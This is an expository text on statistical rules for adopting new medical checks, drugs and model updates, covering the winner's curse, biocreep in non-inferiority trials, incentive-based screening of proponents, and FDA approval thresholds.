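Suppose ten suppliers each offer a new check, and all ten are exactly as good as the old one. The hospital tries each on a separate group of 200,000 patients, so each estimate has a true value of zero and a standard error of 1. The chance that at least one estimate exceeds t is 1 − Φ(t)¹⁰:

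| Cut-off t | Chance that one given check passes | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 16% | 82% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 40% |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 22% |

The highest of the ten estimates is on average about 1.5 cases per 10,000 above zero, purely by chance. This is the *winner's curse*, the tendency for an option's estimate to be too high when people choose it because it did best in noisy data.

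Adopting a check that is exactly as good as the old one causes no regret, so these percentages don't measure the harm, which comes from adopting worse checks. If each of the ten new checks misses 1.17 more cases than the old one, a hospital using the empirical success rule will adopt one of them 72% of the time, for a mean regret of 0.85. That is the worst case when all ten are equally bad, and five times the worst case for a single new check. For the 5% test, the worst wrong-switch regret rises about ninefold, from 0.0082 to 0.075.

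A cut-off produces a winner's curse even with one challenger. If a new check has no advantage and still passes the 5% test, its estimated advantage averages 2.06 standard errors above zero. A stricter test lets through fewer useless checks, but the estimates for those that pass are more exaggerated. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes the same problem in technology companies, which run many experiments on their products and keep the changes that pass. According to *MUSE* (2025), Lee and Shen showed in 2018 that a company overstates its total progress if it sums the measured gains from only its significant experiments.

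### Correcting for the search

Zhang and colleagues simulated up to 100 candidate updates to a model, each with 2,048 test observations. Every candidate was worse than the old model by 0.0205, just beyond the non-inferiority margin of 0.02. Any single candidate would have passed a non-inferiority test at the 5% level only about 3.6% of the time. But a company that released an update if any of 100 candidates passed would have released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% level by the number of candidates reduced that rate to 3.0%.

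Each candidate was only 0.0005 worse than the margin allowed. If each had been 0.03 worse than the old model, the normal model implies that the uncorrected rule would have released one in only about 0.4% of trials. An uncorrected search therefore mostly lets through candidates close to the margin, and a company that treats M as a rough figure would lose little by releasing them. Zhang and colleagues also gave each candidate independent data. Versions of a model from the same training run make many of the same mistakes, so a real search among 100 of them would offer fewer separate chances of a lucky pass.

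Dividing the error level is one of three corrections they describe. The company can instead test a single candidate once at 5% on fresh data, as in the learned-policy method described earlier. Or it can fix the order of testing in advance, test each candidate at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. Under this plan, the company can release a harmful candidate only if the first harmful one in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a poor candidate early in the order can end the search before good ones are tested.

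Setting aside fresh data for a final test can make the hospital less likely to adopt a better check if its supply of data is fixed. Suppose one of the ten new checks is really 2 cases better than the old one and the other nine are no different from it. If the hospital uses all its data on each check and tests each at 0.5%, the cut-off is 2.58 and it adopts the better check about 28% of the time. If it uses half the data to choose the most promising check and the other half to test that check at 5%, it chooses the better check 48% of the time. When it does, that check passes the test 41% of the time, so the hospital adopts the better check about 20% of the time overall.

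Splitting the data is still safer when nobody knows how many candidates the search considered, because the hospital can't tell what to divide 5% by. The same problem arises if a developer repairs a rejected candidate and tests it again on the same data.

### Shrinking the estimates

A hospital using Bayesian methods would correct each estimate instead of the cut-off. Under the sceptical prior from earlier, new checks are on average 0.5 cases worse than the old one, with a variance of 1. If the standard error is also 1, the best guess at a check's true effect is halfway between its estimate and −0.5. Among ten new checks, the one with the highest estimate would on average look about 1.7 cases better than the old check, but its true advantage would average about 0.6.

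The hospital should therefore adopt it, but expect only about a third of the measured gain. If the prior is right, a check with an estimate of 1.2 has the same expected effect whether the hospital tried one check or ten, because the calculation doesn't use the number of checks. Someone without a credible prior can't rely on this result, but can still use the corrections in the previous section, which don't need a prior.

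Shrinkage can also change which check ranks first. Suppose one check has an estimate of 2 from a small trial with a standard error of 2, and another has an estimate of 1.2 with a standard error of 1. Under the same prior, the best guesses are 0 and 0.35, respectively, so the hospital should prefer the second check despite its lower estimate.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) measures the winner's curse in two ways, comparing the winning estimate with either the true effect of the option chosen or the true effect of the best option available. In the ten-check example, the estimate exceeds the chosen check's true effect by about 1.1 and the best check's by about 0.6. The difference, roughly 0.45, is the mean regret from picking the wrong check.

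The prior can come from past experiments. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system for improving prompts, the instructions given to a language model. In each cycle, the variant with the largest measured gain becomes the new default. Multiplying the measured gains along the chain gave a total improvement of 29.4%, which the paper calls optimistically biased. Across all the variants, the average effect was 1.02%, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.88%, and the typical standard error was 3.05%. The weight on a variant's own result is then

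1.88² / (1.88² + 3.05²) = 0.28.

A variant with a measured gain of 8% therefore has an expected gain of about 2.9%.

### When each winner becomes the next default

Losses can also add up over repeated switches when the rule has a non-inferiority margin. If the hospital accepts a loss of up to M and then makes the new check its default, the next check can be worse by another M. The old check caught about 20 cases per 10,000 patients. If M is 1 case per 10,000, ten switches could halve that number even though each one stays within the margin.

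Drug researchers call this *biocreep*. How fast it happens depends on the size of the trials. Suppose that ten proposals arrive in turn, each 0.5 cases worse than the check then in use, and the hospital applies a 2.5% non-inferiority test with M = 1:

| Standard error of each trial | Chance that each proposal passes | Expected loss after ten proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 24% | 1.2 |
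| 0.2 | 71% | 3.5 |

Larger trials speed up the decline because they reliably show that a loss of 0.5 is within the margin. They protect against accidental harm but not against losses the hospital has agreed to accept.

The problem is most serious when the new option has no clear advantage to offset a loss. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found many such comparisons between stents and heart valves from different manufacturers, with margins that often allowed more than 1.5 times the rate of bad outcomes. Three generations of devices, each worse than the last by a factor of 1.5, could raise that rate to about 3.4 times the original.

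### Simulated chains of drug trials

Whether biocreep happens in practice depends on which proposals arrive and how the comparator changes. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials, each with 500 patients per group. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo had bad outcomes at 1.5 times the rate of those on the drug. Each later trial required a new drug to keep at least half of the current standard's effect. The researchers drew the new drugs' true effects at random from nine distributions and ran 1,000 chains for each.

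They counted a drug as ineffective if the placebo rate was at most 1.1 times the drug's rate, and as harmful if the drug was worse than a placebo. The table gives the share of chains in which such a drug won approval, for the smallest trials. The typical setting has new drugs that are on average slightly weaker than the original:

| How the drugs' effects change over time | Ineffective drug, typical setting | Ineffective drug, worst setting | Harmful drug, worst setting |
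|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Varies randomly between trials | 1.4% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Declines steadily | 1.9% | 16.3% | 4.9% |

The steady decline represents patients who respond to this class of drug leaving the trials because they already have a treatment that works. The share of patients who could benefit fell from 95% to 45% over the chain. Larger trials helped less under this decline, and ineffective drugs still won approval in up to 10.2% of chains. When the researchers ignored the uncertainty in the standard drug's estimated effect, the highest approval rates rose to 48% for ineffective drugs and 36% for harmful ones.

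The rates were low with constant effects partly because an approved drug became the new standard only if its estimated effect was higher than the old standard's. In the typical setting, the standard's median effect was still 1.5 after the last trial, and it had fallen below about 1.29 in only 5% of chains. A hospital that made every non-inferior check its new default would not have this protection.

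The winner's curse also contributed. In chains that declined steadily to an ineffective drug, the first trial had overestimated the original drug's effect more than usual, with an average estimate of about 1.9 compared with 1.7 in the other chains. Overestimating the original effect makes half of it look larger than it is, so later drugs pass too easily.

*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) concludes, less reassuringly, that the risk may be great even when the standard drug's effect is constant. The two results are compatible because this study defines success more strictly. It counts approval of a new drug, such as an antibiotic for pneumonia, as harmful if the drug loses more than a set share of the standard drug's effect, even if it still beats a placebo. The study recommends comparing each new drug with the best one available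 and allowing for bias in the estimate of that drug's effect.

Poorly run trials add to the risk. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. Each such mistake lowers the standard that the next treatment has to meet.

### What published trials show

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected 174 non-inferiority trials and estimated the probability that a treatment that passed had a true effect below the standard's. The median probability was 56%. Among trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the median margin was 10 percentage points.

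The 56% depends on an assumption about which treatments enter trials. Gladstone and Vach considered three:

| Share of new treatments that are worse before the trial | Average share that are worse among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

The headline figure comes from the middle row, and the trials' margins account for only the difference between the columns. The measure also counts every loss equally, including those well inside the margin, so it doesn't show how much patients lose. It does show that passing a non-inferiority test is weak evidence that a treatment is at least as good as the standard one.

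Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, located results for 63 registered trials and reported that the new treatments were slightly better on average, so a decline was "not imminent, at least on average". Eleven completed trials had no available results, and their results may have been less favourable. An average over many fields could also hide a decline in one of them.

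*Fast-Tracked but Falling Short?* reports that the FDA approved 23 systemic antibiotics between 2010 and 2025, all based on non-inferiority trials, and that none showed a better cure rate than its comparator. This doesn't establish a decline in effectiveness, since a new antibiotic can be valuable against resistant bacteria without curing more patients in a trial. But patients depend on those trials using appropriate margins and comparators.

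### Small gains forgone

A hospital could avoid biocreep by insisting on a superiority test at every step, but it would then turn down many real improvements. Suppose ten proposals arrive in turn, each measured with a standard error of 1. In one hospital, each is 0.5 cases better than the check in use, and in another, each is 0.5 worse. The possible gain or loss is 5 cases per 10,000:

| Rule at each step | Expected gain if each proposal is better | Expected loss if each proposal is worse |
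|---|---|---|
| Empirical success | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Non-inferiority test, M = 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| One-standard-error rule | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| One-sided test at 5% | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The 5% test misses almost nine-tenths of the available improvement. In a mixture of the two kinds of proposal, the empirical success rule does better than the 5% test whenever more than about a third are improvements. Tail regret is also a weaker reason for a high cut-off in a long series of decisions than in a single one.

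The table assumes that each proposal improves on whatever the hospital is using. Developers often build on their own last version instead, whether or not anyone adopted it. The fifth proposal is then 2.5 cases better than the old check and passes the 5% test 80% of the time, so a strict rule mainly delays the gains.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, found such delays in simulations of updates to diagnostic software. When a developer retrained a model on a growing dataset, the model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detected) ended at about 95–96% under every updating rule. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 92% if the regulator approved every update and 82.5% under the strictest updating rule.

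### Fixed comparators and loss budgets

Feng and colleagues also tested the main remedies for biocreep. They used a margin of 5 percentage points and compared rules that differed in what each update had to match. In one simulation, the proposals gradually got worse, slipping by 2.5 points on one measure while gaining 1.25 on another. In a second, they improved for 15 periods and then alternately declined and improved. In a third, each was 4 points better than the model in use. The table gives specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the software correctly clears:

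| Each update must match | Worsening proposals, final | Fluctuating proposals, final | Large improvements, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last approved model | 71.9% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| The original model | 77.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| All previously approved models, with an error budget | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Nothing (approve every update) | No better than chance | 71.2% | 79.0% |
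| No updates allowed | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

Comparing each update with the last approved model allowed biocreep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approvals. Comparing it with the original model prevented biocreep, but once the software had improved, the regulator could approve updates that lost most of the improvement. Comparing it with every earlier model avoided both problems, but the software improved more slowly when the proposed updates were good.

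A fixed comparator also has to remain a fair benchmark. Software developers can rerun an old model on new data, but a hospital that retired its old check would have to rely on records from different patients, which raises the constancy problem again. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margins in migraine trials partly on the original placebo-controlled data, but those data become less relevant as care changes. When researchers know the options in advance, they can avoid a chain of comparisons. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* tests all the candidate lengths of a treatment course in one trial, instead of comparing ten days with fourteen and then seven with ten.

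The error budget in the third row limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 periods. Without such a limit, a hospital that runs twenty tests at 5% on checks that only just fail its standard will wrongly adopt at least one 64% of the time. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) sets a total error probability for all future tests and divides it among them in shrinking shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. With a total of 5%, the cut-off is 1.96 for the first test, 3.3 for the tenth and 4.4 for the hundredth.

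This keeps the chance of ever making an error below 5%, but is hard to justify in terms of regret. The cut-off for the tenth check implies a harm weight above 23,000, although patients are no more vulnerable at the tenth check than at the first. With the ten small improvements in the earlier table, the expected gain would fall to 0.08 cases out of a possible 5. Feng and colleagues avoid this by returning each portion to the budget after 15 periods, but this gives up the lifetime guarantee.

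Strict levels are easier to meet when evidence takes less work to collect. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that two classification models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where their answers differ. If they disagree on 1% of inputs, the new model can be at most 1 percentage point worse, and this is known without checking any answers. In tests, this bound was enough to approve 56% of harmless updates, and one error budget covers an unlimited series of updates. However, the error budget does not stop permitted losses from adding up. Twenty updates, each correctly judged to lower accuracy by less than 1 point, could together lower it by almost 20 points.

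A separate *loss budget* limits the total loss allowed over repeated replacements. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes one for AI agents that modify their own prompts, memory and tools. Each update must show a meaningful improvement over the current version on a main goal, and must stay within a margin of a fixed reference version on a list of protected abilities. Replacing the reference requires a separate test against the old one, and the losses allowed at each replacement count towards the budget. Lonkar has not tried the scheme on a real agent.

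Splitting a loss budget across several switches requires much larger trials. Suppose the hospital will accept a total loss of 1 case per 10,000 over ten switches. If it compares every new check with the original, it can use the full margin of 1 per 10,000 each time, and a trial of about 770,000 patients gives an equally good check a 50% chance of passing. If it compares each check with the previous one and allows a loss of 0.1 per 10,000 per switch, it needs about 77 million patients per trial for the same chance. Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise for medical software, in which an automatic rule handles routine updates and human experts do a full review every couple of years.

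## Proponents, incentives and keeping to an announced rule

The earlier sections take trial results as given. In practice, a supplier decides whether to run a trial, often knows more about the new check than anyone else, and profits if hospitals adopt it. The strictness of the rule therefore affects which checks suppliers put through a trial. Tetenov uses this effect to defend significance tests without assuming the very high harm weights they otherwise imply.

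### The screening game

Suppose a regulator decides which checks hospitals may buy. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a cut-off and commits to it.
2. The supplier, who knows the true effect Δ, decides whether to pay c for a trial.
3. If the trial goes ahead, both sides see the estimate X.
4. The regulator approves the check if X passes the cut-off. Approval is worth b to the supplier.

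The supplier pays c for a trial whatever the result and earns b if the method is approved. If A is the chance of approval, its expected profit is A × b − c, so a trial is worth running only if A is above c/b.

Under a cut-off rule, A rises with Δ. For a check exactly as good as the old one, A is the level of the test, α. If the regulator sets

α = c/b,

the supplier of such a check breaks even on average. The supplier of a worse check expects to lose money and stays away, while the supplier of a better one expects a profit.

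Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, so that c/b is 5%. With a standard error of 1 case per 10,000 patients, different levels have these effects:

| Test level | Suppliers who run a trial | Chance of approval for a check that is 1 case better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | All except those whose check is more than 1.64 cases worse | 84% |
| 10% | All except those whose check is more than 0.36 cases worse | 39% |
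| 5% | Those whose check is better | 26% |
| 1% | Those whose check is at least 0.68 cases better | 9% |

A test looser than 5% leads proponents to submit some harmful checks. A stricter test deters them from submitting some good checks and rejects more of the good ones they do submit, with no gain in safety.

When the supply of checks doesn't depend on the rule, a regulator who minimizes worst-case loss never approves anything. In this game, harmful checks never reach a trial under the 5% test, so the worst-case loss is zero and the regulator can still approve good checks. The game also explains why a test might limit only the chance of a wrong switch and ignore how much harm it would do, since a supplier who stays away does no harm, however bad its check is.

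Repeated trials don't help the supplier of a useless check, because each one costs another $50 million. Running ten at once would cost $500 million for a 40% chance of earning $1 billion.

### How many proposals are bad

Tetenov's level is right for a regulator who fears an almost unlimited supply of bad proposals. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, argues that this fear is reasonable because anyone can think of changes that make things worse. A regulator who expects a fair number of good proposals should be more lenient. Setting the cut-off slightly below the deterrent one makes every good check more likely to pass. It also lets in extra suppliers, but they do little harm because their checks are only slightly worse than the old one.

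The size of this effect can be worked out for the sceptical prior used earlier, under which 69% of possible checks are worse than the old one. The other rows add more bad checks to the mix. The regulator weighs both errors equally, and c/b is 5%:

| Share of possible checks that are worse | Best cut-off if every check gets a trial | Best cut-off if suppliers decide |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
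| 93% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 98% | 2.1 | 1.5 |

As the share approaches 100%, the middle column rises without limit and the last column approaches 1.645. A regulator who doubts most proposals can therefore use a lower cut-off when suppliers pay for their own trials, because the suppliers of the worst checks drop out. But the share is hard to estimate, since nobody sees the proposals that a strict rule has deterred.

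The game also assumes that suppliers know Δ. Tetenov shows that the same test works for suppliers who are unsure, provided that the benefit of approval doesn't grow too steeply with quality. When it does, as in markets with a few enormous successes, screening can fail. In one of his examples, approval is worth nothing to the supplier if the product is worse by 1, but it is worth 1 unit if the product is no different and 10 units if it is better by 1. A trial costs half a unit, so the test's level is 50%. A supplier who sees a 90% chance that its product is worse and a 10% chance that it is better expects a profit of 0.34 units from a trial, although the regulator expects a loss of 0.06.

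### What the numbers imply for drugs

The regulator also has to know c and b. For an average drug, Tetenov divides the $119 million cost of the final stage of trials by an estimated profit of $802 million, which gives a level of 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, which lowers the level to 2.7%.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, ask instead whether a company could profit by testing a placebo. They assume trial costs of $50 million and simplify the FDA's practice into three standards:

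| Standard | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected gain if approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two significant trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| One significant trial out of two | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

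The last standard is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. The table overstates the temptation because it leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers who refuse to pay for doubtful drugs. Estimates of trial costs also vary widely, and the result changes in proportion to them.

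If a test does little to deter companies from trying useless drugs, approval can become weak evidence that a drug works. In another of their examples, a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and a 5% test detects effective drugs 80% of the time. Useless drugs are then worth testing, and if companies test 20 of them for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are useless.

Strict levels also keep good products out of trials. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, count a good product that never enters a trial as a missed improvement, and let companies choose the size of their trials. Strict levels affect drugs for rare diseases most, because their revenue is low relative to trial costs. In data on three major categories of drugs, Hossain and colleagues find that a 5% level fits the median revenue well. A regulator who must use one level for everything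 can change the financial incentives instead. Tetenov gives the example of the US Orphan Drug Act, which in effect lowers c and raises b for drugs against rare diseases.

### Tests as contracts

Bates and colleagues replace the single level with a contract that caps a company's profit according to its evidence. They measure evidence with an *e-value*, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the challenger is no better than the default. A company that spends c on a trial may earn up to c times the e-value, so one with a useless product can't expect to recover more than it spent.

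In the hospital's model, one e-value is exp(X/s − 1/2). It averages exactly 1 when Δ = 0 and 2.7 when the new check is one standard error better. The estimate of 1.2 gives an e-value of 2.0, so the supplier could earn up to about $101 million, whereas under a 5% test it would have earned nothing.

The regulator can let the company choose among all possible e-values. Bates and colleagues prove that a company that knows its product and its market will choose an all-or-nothing licence, which is a significance test at level c/b. A company with a $200 million market picks a test at the 25% level and one with a $10 billion market picks a test at the 0.5% level, although the regulator knows neither market. This requires a regulator that can cap profits, which the FDA can't do.

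The contract can also cover evidence that builds up over time. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) let a company stop testing whenever it likes. They use a running score that, for a useless product, has a probability of at most 1/*a* of ever reaching *a*. Such a product's expected payment at each milestone is therefore at most the promised payment divided by *a*, and these expected payments must total no more than *c*. If *c* is $50 million, a regulator could allow $250 million of profit when the score first reaches 10 and another $500 million when it reaches 20. This version charges the company only once, at the start, although real trials cost more the longer they run.

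Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, use contracts to find out what companies believe. For example, a supplier might choose between paying $40 million for a test at the 1% level and $220 million for one at the 10% level, with approval worth $1 billion. Its check is either useless or 2 cases better. A supplier that thinks these equally likely expects to gain $151 million from the strict test and $212 million from the lenient one, so it picks the lenient test. A supplier that sees a 90% chance that its check is useless expects to gain $6 million from the strict test and lose $54 million on the lenient one, so it picks the strict test. A single level for all suppliers can't match the test to each one's prospects in this way.

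### When testing is cheap

If c is close to zero, so is the level that deters bad proposals. If a software team can run a test for $1,000 and gains $1 million from a release, the level that deters its bad proposals is 0.1%. If the test costs $10, the level falls to 0.001%, a cut-off of 4.3 standard errors. If testing is free, no level above zero deters anyone.

Researchers who can easily collect another sample are in a similar position. They can respond to a stricter threshold by making more attempts, so correcting for a fixed number of attempts isn't enough. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) describes thresholds that account for this response.

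The same reasoning applies to the corrections for many challengers in the previous section. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that a correction is appropriate to the extent that research costs don't rise with the number of hypotheses. If a supplier pays $50 million for each of ten trials, the cost already deters it from testing useless checks. If one $50 million trial measures ten independent outcomes, and success on any of them at the 5% level brings approval, a useless check has a 40% chance of passing and an expected profit of about $350 million. Testing each outcome at the 0.5% level removes that profit.

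A regulator could also restore the missing cost with a fee. In Tetenov's extreme version, the regulator ignores the data and approves any supplier that spends exactly what approval of a useless product would be worth to them. If better products earn more, only suppliers with good products would pay. This works only if suppliers know their products well, and a fee also keeps out good products that would earn little.

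Deterrence ends at approval because it depends on what a company knows before a trial and gives the company no reason to publish what it learns later. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of Merck, which delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

### When the proponent is also the judge

A supplier that makes the decision itself can ignore any level. This does no harm if the supplier also bears the losses. A hospital that designs its own check and cares only about its patients gains nothing by adopting a worse one, so it can use the rules from the earlier sections. Problems arise when the decision-maker benefits from a challenger that harms others, for example a manager whose promotion depends on the new system. Chugg and colleagues describe work by Velasevic and others on one such case, where the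 provider of an AI service could secretly replace its model with a worse one. The proposed remedy is a contract that ties the provider to statistical tests.

A proponent who controls the length of the trial has some of the same power. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) summarizes a model by Henry and Ottaviani in which the proponent can stop testing as soon as the judge is just willing to approve. In another version, the judge commits to a threshold in advance, which takes that choice away from the proponent.

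### The temptation to depart from the rule

Keeping to the rule is difficult in Tetenov's game because only suppliers with better checks run trials under the 5% test. The regulator can therefore infer that even a check that fails is better than the old one, and patients would gain from its approval. But if the regulator approved half of the failures, a useless check would have a 52.5% chance of approval, and its supplier would have an expected profit of $475 million.

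A regulator also does harm by being stricter than its announced rule. If it turned down half of the checks that passed, approval would in effect be worth $500 million, and suppliers whose checks were better by less than 0.36 cases would stop running trials.

When a good check fails its trial, a safer remedy is to let the supplier pay for a second one. A supplier whose check is 1 case better has a 26% chance of passing each time, so it would need about four trials on average, at a total cost of $193 million. A supplier whose check is worse would expect to lose money on every further trial.

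### When a rule looks wrong after the data

A decision-maker may want to abandon a rule after seeing the data, even when no supplier is involved. Lim and Park, in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, call a rule *dynamically consistent* if the decision-maker still wants to follow it at that point, and they show that minimax-regret rules can fail this test.

Their main example is an experiment in Saudi Arabia. Researchers told a random half of 500 men how many other men supported women working outside the home, which most had underestimated. Each man could then sign his wife up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 who were not told. The one-sided p-value is 0.041, so a 5% test supports providing the information. The empirical success rule also supports providing it, but the minimax-regret rule supports withholding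 it.

This rule applies when a coin toss assigns each person to a group and neither success rate is known beforehand. It counts each success with the treatment, and each failure without it, as a vote in favour, rather than setting a cut-off on the estimated effect. Here that makes 7 + 15 = 22 votes out of 46, one short of half. Most men in both groups did not sign up, and the coin tosses had put more men in the informed group, so refusals there outnumbered those in the other group.

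Before the experiment, the vote count makes sense. The chance that one person's result is a vote in favour depends only on the difference between the two success rates, and the rule achieves the smallest possible worst-case mean regret. After the experiment, everyone can see that the groups are unequal, but the rule does not adjust for this.

The economist Jörg Stoye gives a more extreme example. A treatment succeeds for 99 of 100 people and the default for 550 of 1,000, a gap of 44 percentage points with a standard error of about 2. Only 549 of the 1,100 votes favour the treatment, so the rule keeps the default. Lim and Park trace this to the worst case the rule guards against, which for 1,100 people is a true difference of about 2.3 points in either direction. The rule is the best choice for someone who is certain that the difference has that size, and such a person would still believe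 it after seeing a gap of 44 points.

The Saudi subgroup's p-value makes the evidence about the treatment look stronger than it is, because Lim and Park searched many overlapping subgroups for disagreements and found only two at the 5% level. The subgroup still shows clearly how the rule behaves. Lim and Park prefer the confidence-interval regret rule described earlier, which here is the same as empirical success. The change loses little in this problem, since empirical success also minimizes worst-case regret in large samples.

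A hospital choosing between two methods for its own patients has little reason to follow a rule that the data have made absurd. No supplier is adjusting to its decision, so it loses nothing by changing its mind. Its main reason to commit is to stop its staff from picking whichever analysis gives the answer they want, and a rule that still looks sensible once the data are in does this better. A regulator that faces informed suppliers, by contrast, should expect to turn down some checks that it believes are better, because the suppliers of worse ones are watching what it does.

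## Deference in drug approval and automated driving

The hospital's harm weight K has been hypothetical so far. In drug approval and automated driving, researchers have estimated the harm from both kinds of error, in deaths or in measures that include deaths. Their estimates show how much deference the evidence supports in each field.

### Weighing useless drugs against missed ones

Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for nothing, and rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, estimate both losses from 2010 data on the health of the US population. They give each disease a severity score:

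severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease).

A year lived with disability counts for between 0 and 1, depending on the condition. Mild anaemia counts for 0.005 and the terminal phase of cancer without medication for 0.519. The resulting score is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which has better treatments. The harm done by a useless drug is scored by applying the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment. This gives 0.07, which is used for every disease. Missing a good drug for pancreatic cancer is then about ten times as bad as approving a useless one (K = 0.1). For prostate cancer, approving the useless drug is slightly worse (K = 1.4).

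They assume that a new drug either works by a fixed amount or does nothing except cause side effects, and that the two are equally likely. In the present notation, the best cut-off is

t = d/2 − ln(R)/d,

where d is the effect of a working drug in standard errors and R is the loss from missing it divided by the loss from approving a useless one. If the two losses are equal, ln(R) is zero, and the estimate must reach half the effect of a working drug. The worse it is to miss a drug, the lower the cut-off.

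They choose the size of the trial at the same time. A larger trial prevents more mistakes, but it gives more people a possibly useless drug and delays a good one for everybody else. The results for eight of their 25 diseases are:

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Cut-off t | Best test level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 0.59 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 0.97 | 16.6% |
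| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 1.06 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 1.40 | 8.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 1.64 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 1.85 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 2.22 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 2.25 | 1.2% |

The best significance level is above the usual 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for the other five. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), reports ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

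In a pancreatic cancer trial with 1,027 patients per group, a test at the 2.5% significance level would miss a working drug 19% of the time, compared with 1.2% at the best level. If a death counts as 1, the average loss after the trial is about 6.9 per 100 patients at the 2.5% level and 1.4 at the best level.

#### How far to trust the levels

The strict levels for milder diseases depend on larger trials. A conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a working drug has 1,345 patients per group. At that size, the formula gives a best level of about 4% for prostate cancer, which is looser than the FDA's. The model reaches 1.2% only because it also assumes 2,414 patients per group, enough to make both errors rare. It therefore supports bigger trials for prostate cancer drugs more clearly than it supports a stricter test in the trials companies now run. The conclusion for pancreatic cancer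 still holds in the conventional trial, where the best level is about 18%.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes a missed drug would have relieved the whole burden of the disease. But the working drug in the model has a small effect, with the average treated patient doing better than only about 55% of untreated patients. If such a drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the two losses would be about equal, and the best level in the same trial would fall from 28% to about 8%, still more than three times the usual level. The harm figure could also be too low for cancer, since it is an average for medical treatment in general and many cancer drugs are highly toxic.

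The best significance level also depends on the assumed chance that the drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if this chance were 60% instead of 50%, the best level for pancreatic cancer would rise to 51.2%. The cut-off would then be just below zero, so a drug could win approval after doing slightly worse than a placebo. If only one candidate in ten worked, the best level with 1,027 patients per group would be about 9%.

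They also calculate that the conventional 2.5% test with 90% power would be the best choice for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. All 25 diseases are more severe than that, and only one is rarer. The implied harm weight is 3.5, far below the 280 from worst-case regret, because the model leaves out improvements that the trial would probably miss.

### What the FDA now requires

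The FDA traditionally expected two successful trials, although US law has allowed approval on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" since 1997. In February 2026, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would become the agency's default. At the time, Makary was the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biological products.

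They note that requiring two trials instead of one cuts the chance of approving an inert drug from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. They argue that this protection matters less now that developers know more about how their drugs work and can check intermediate effects in the body. A single pivotal trial costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million and may take years. They add that two badly designed trials can be less informative than one good one. They also say the FDA may still ask for a second trial when a drug's mechanism is vague or a trial has a flaw.

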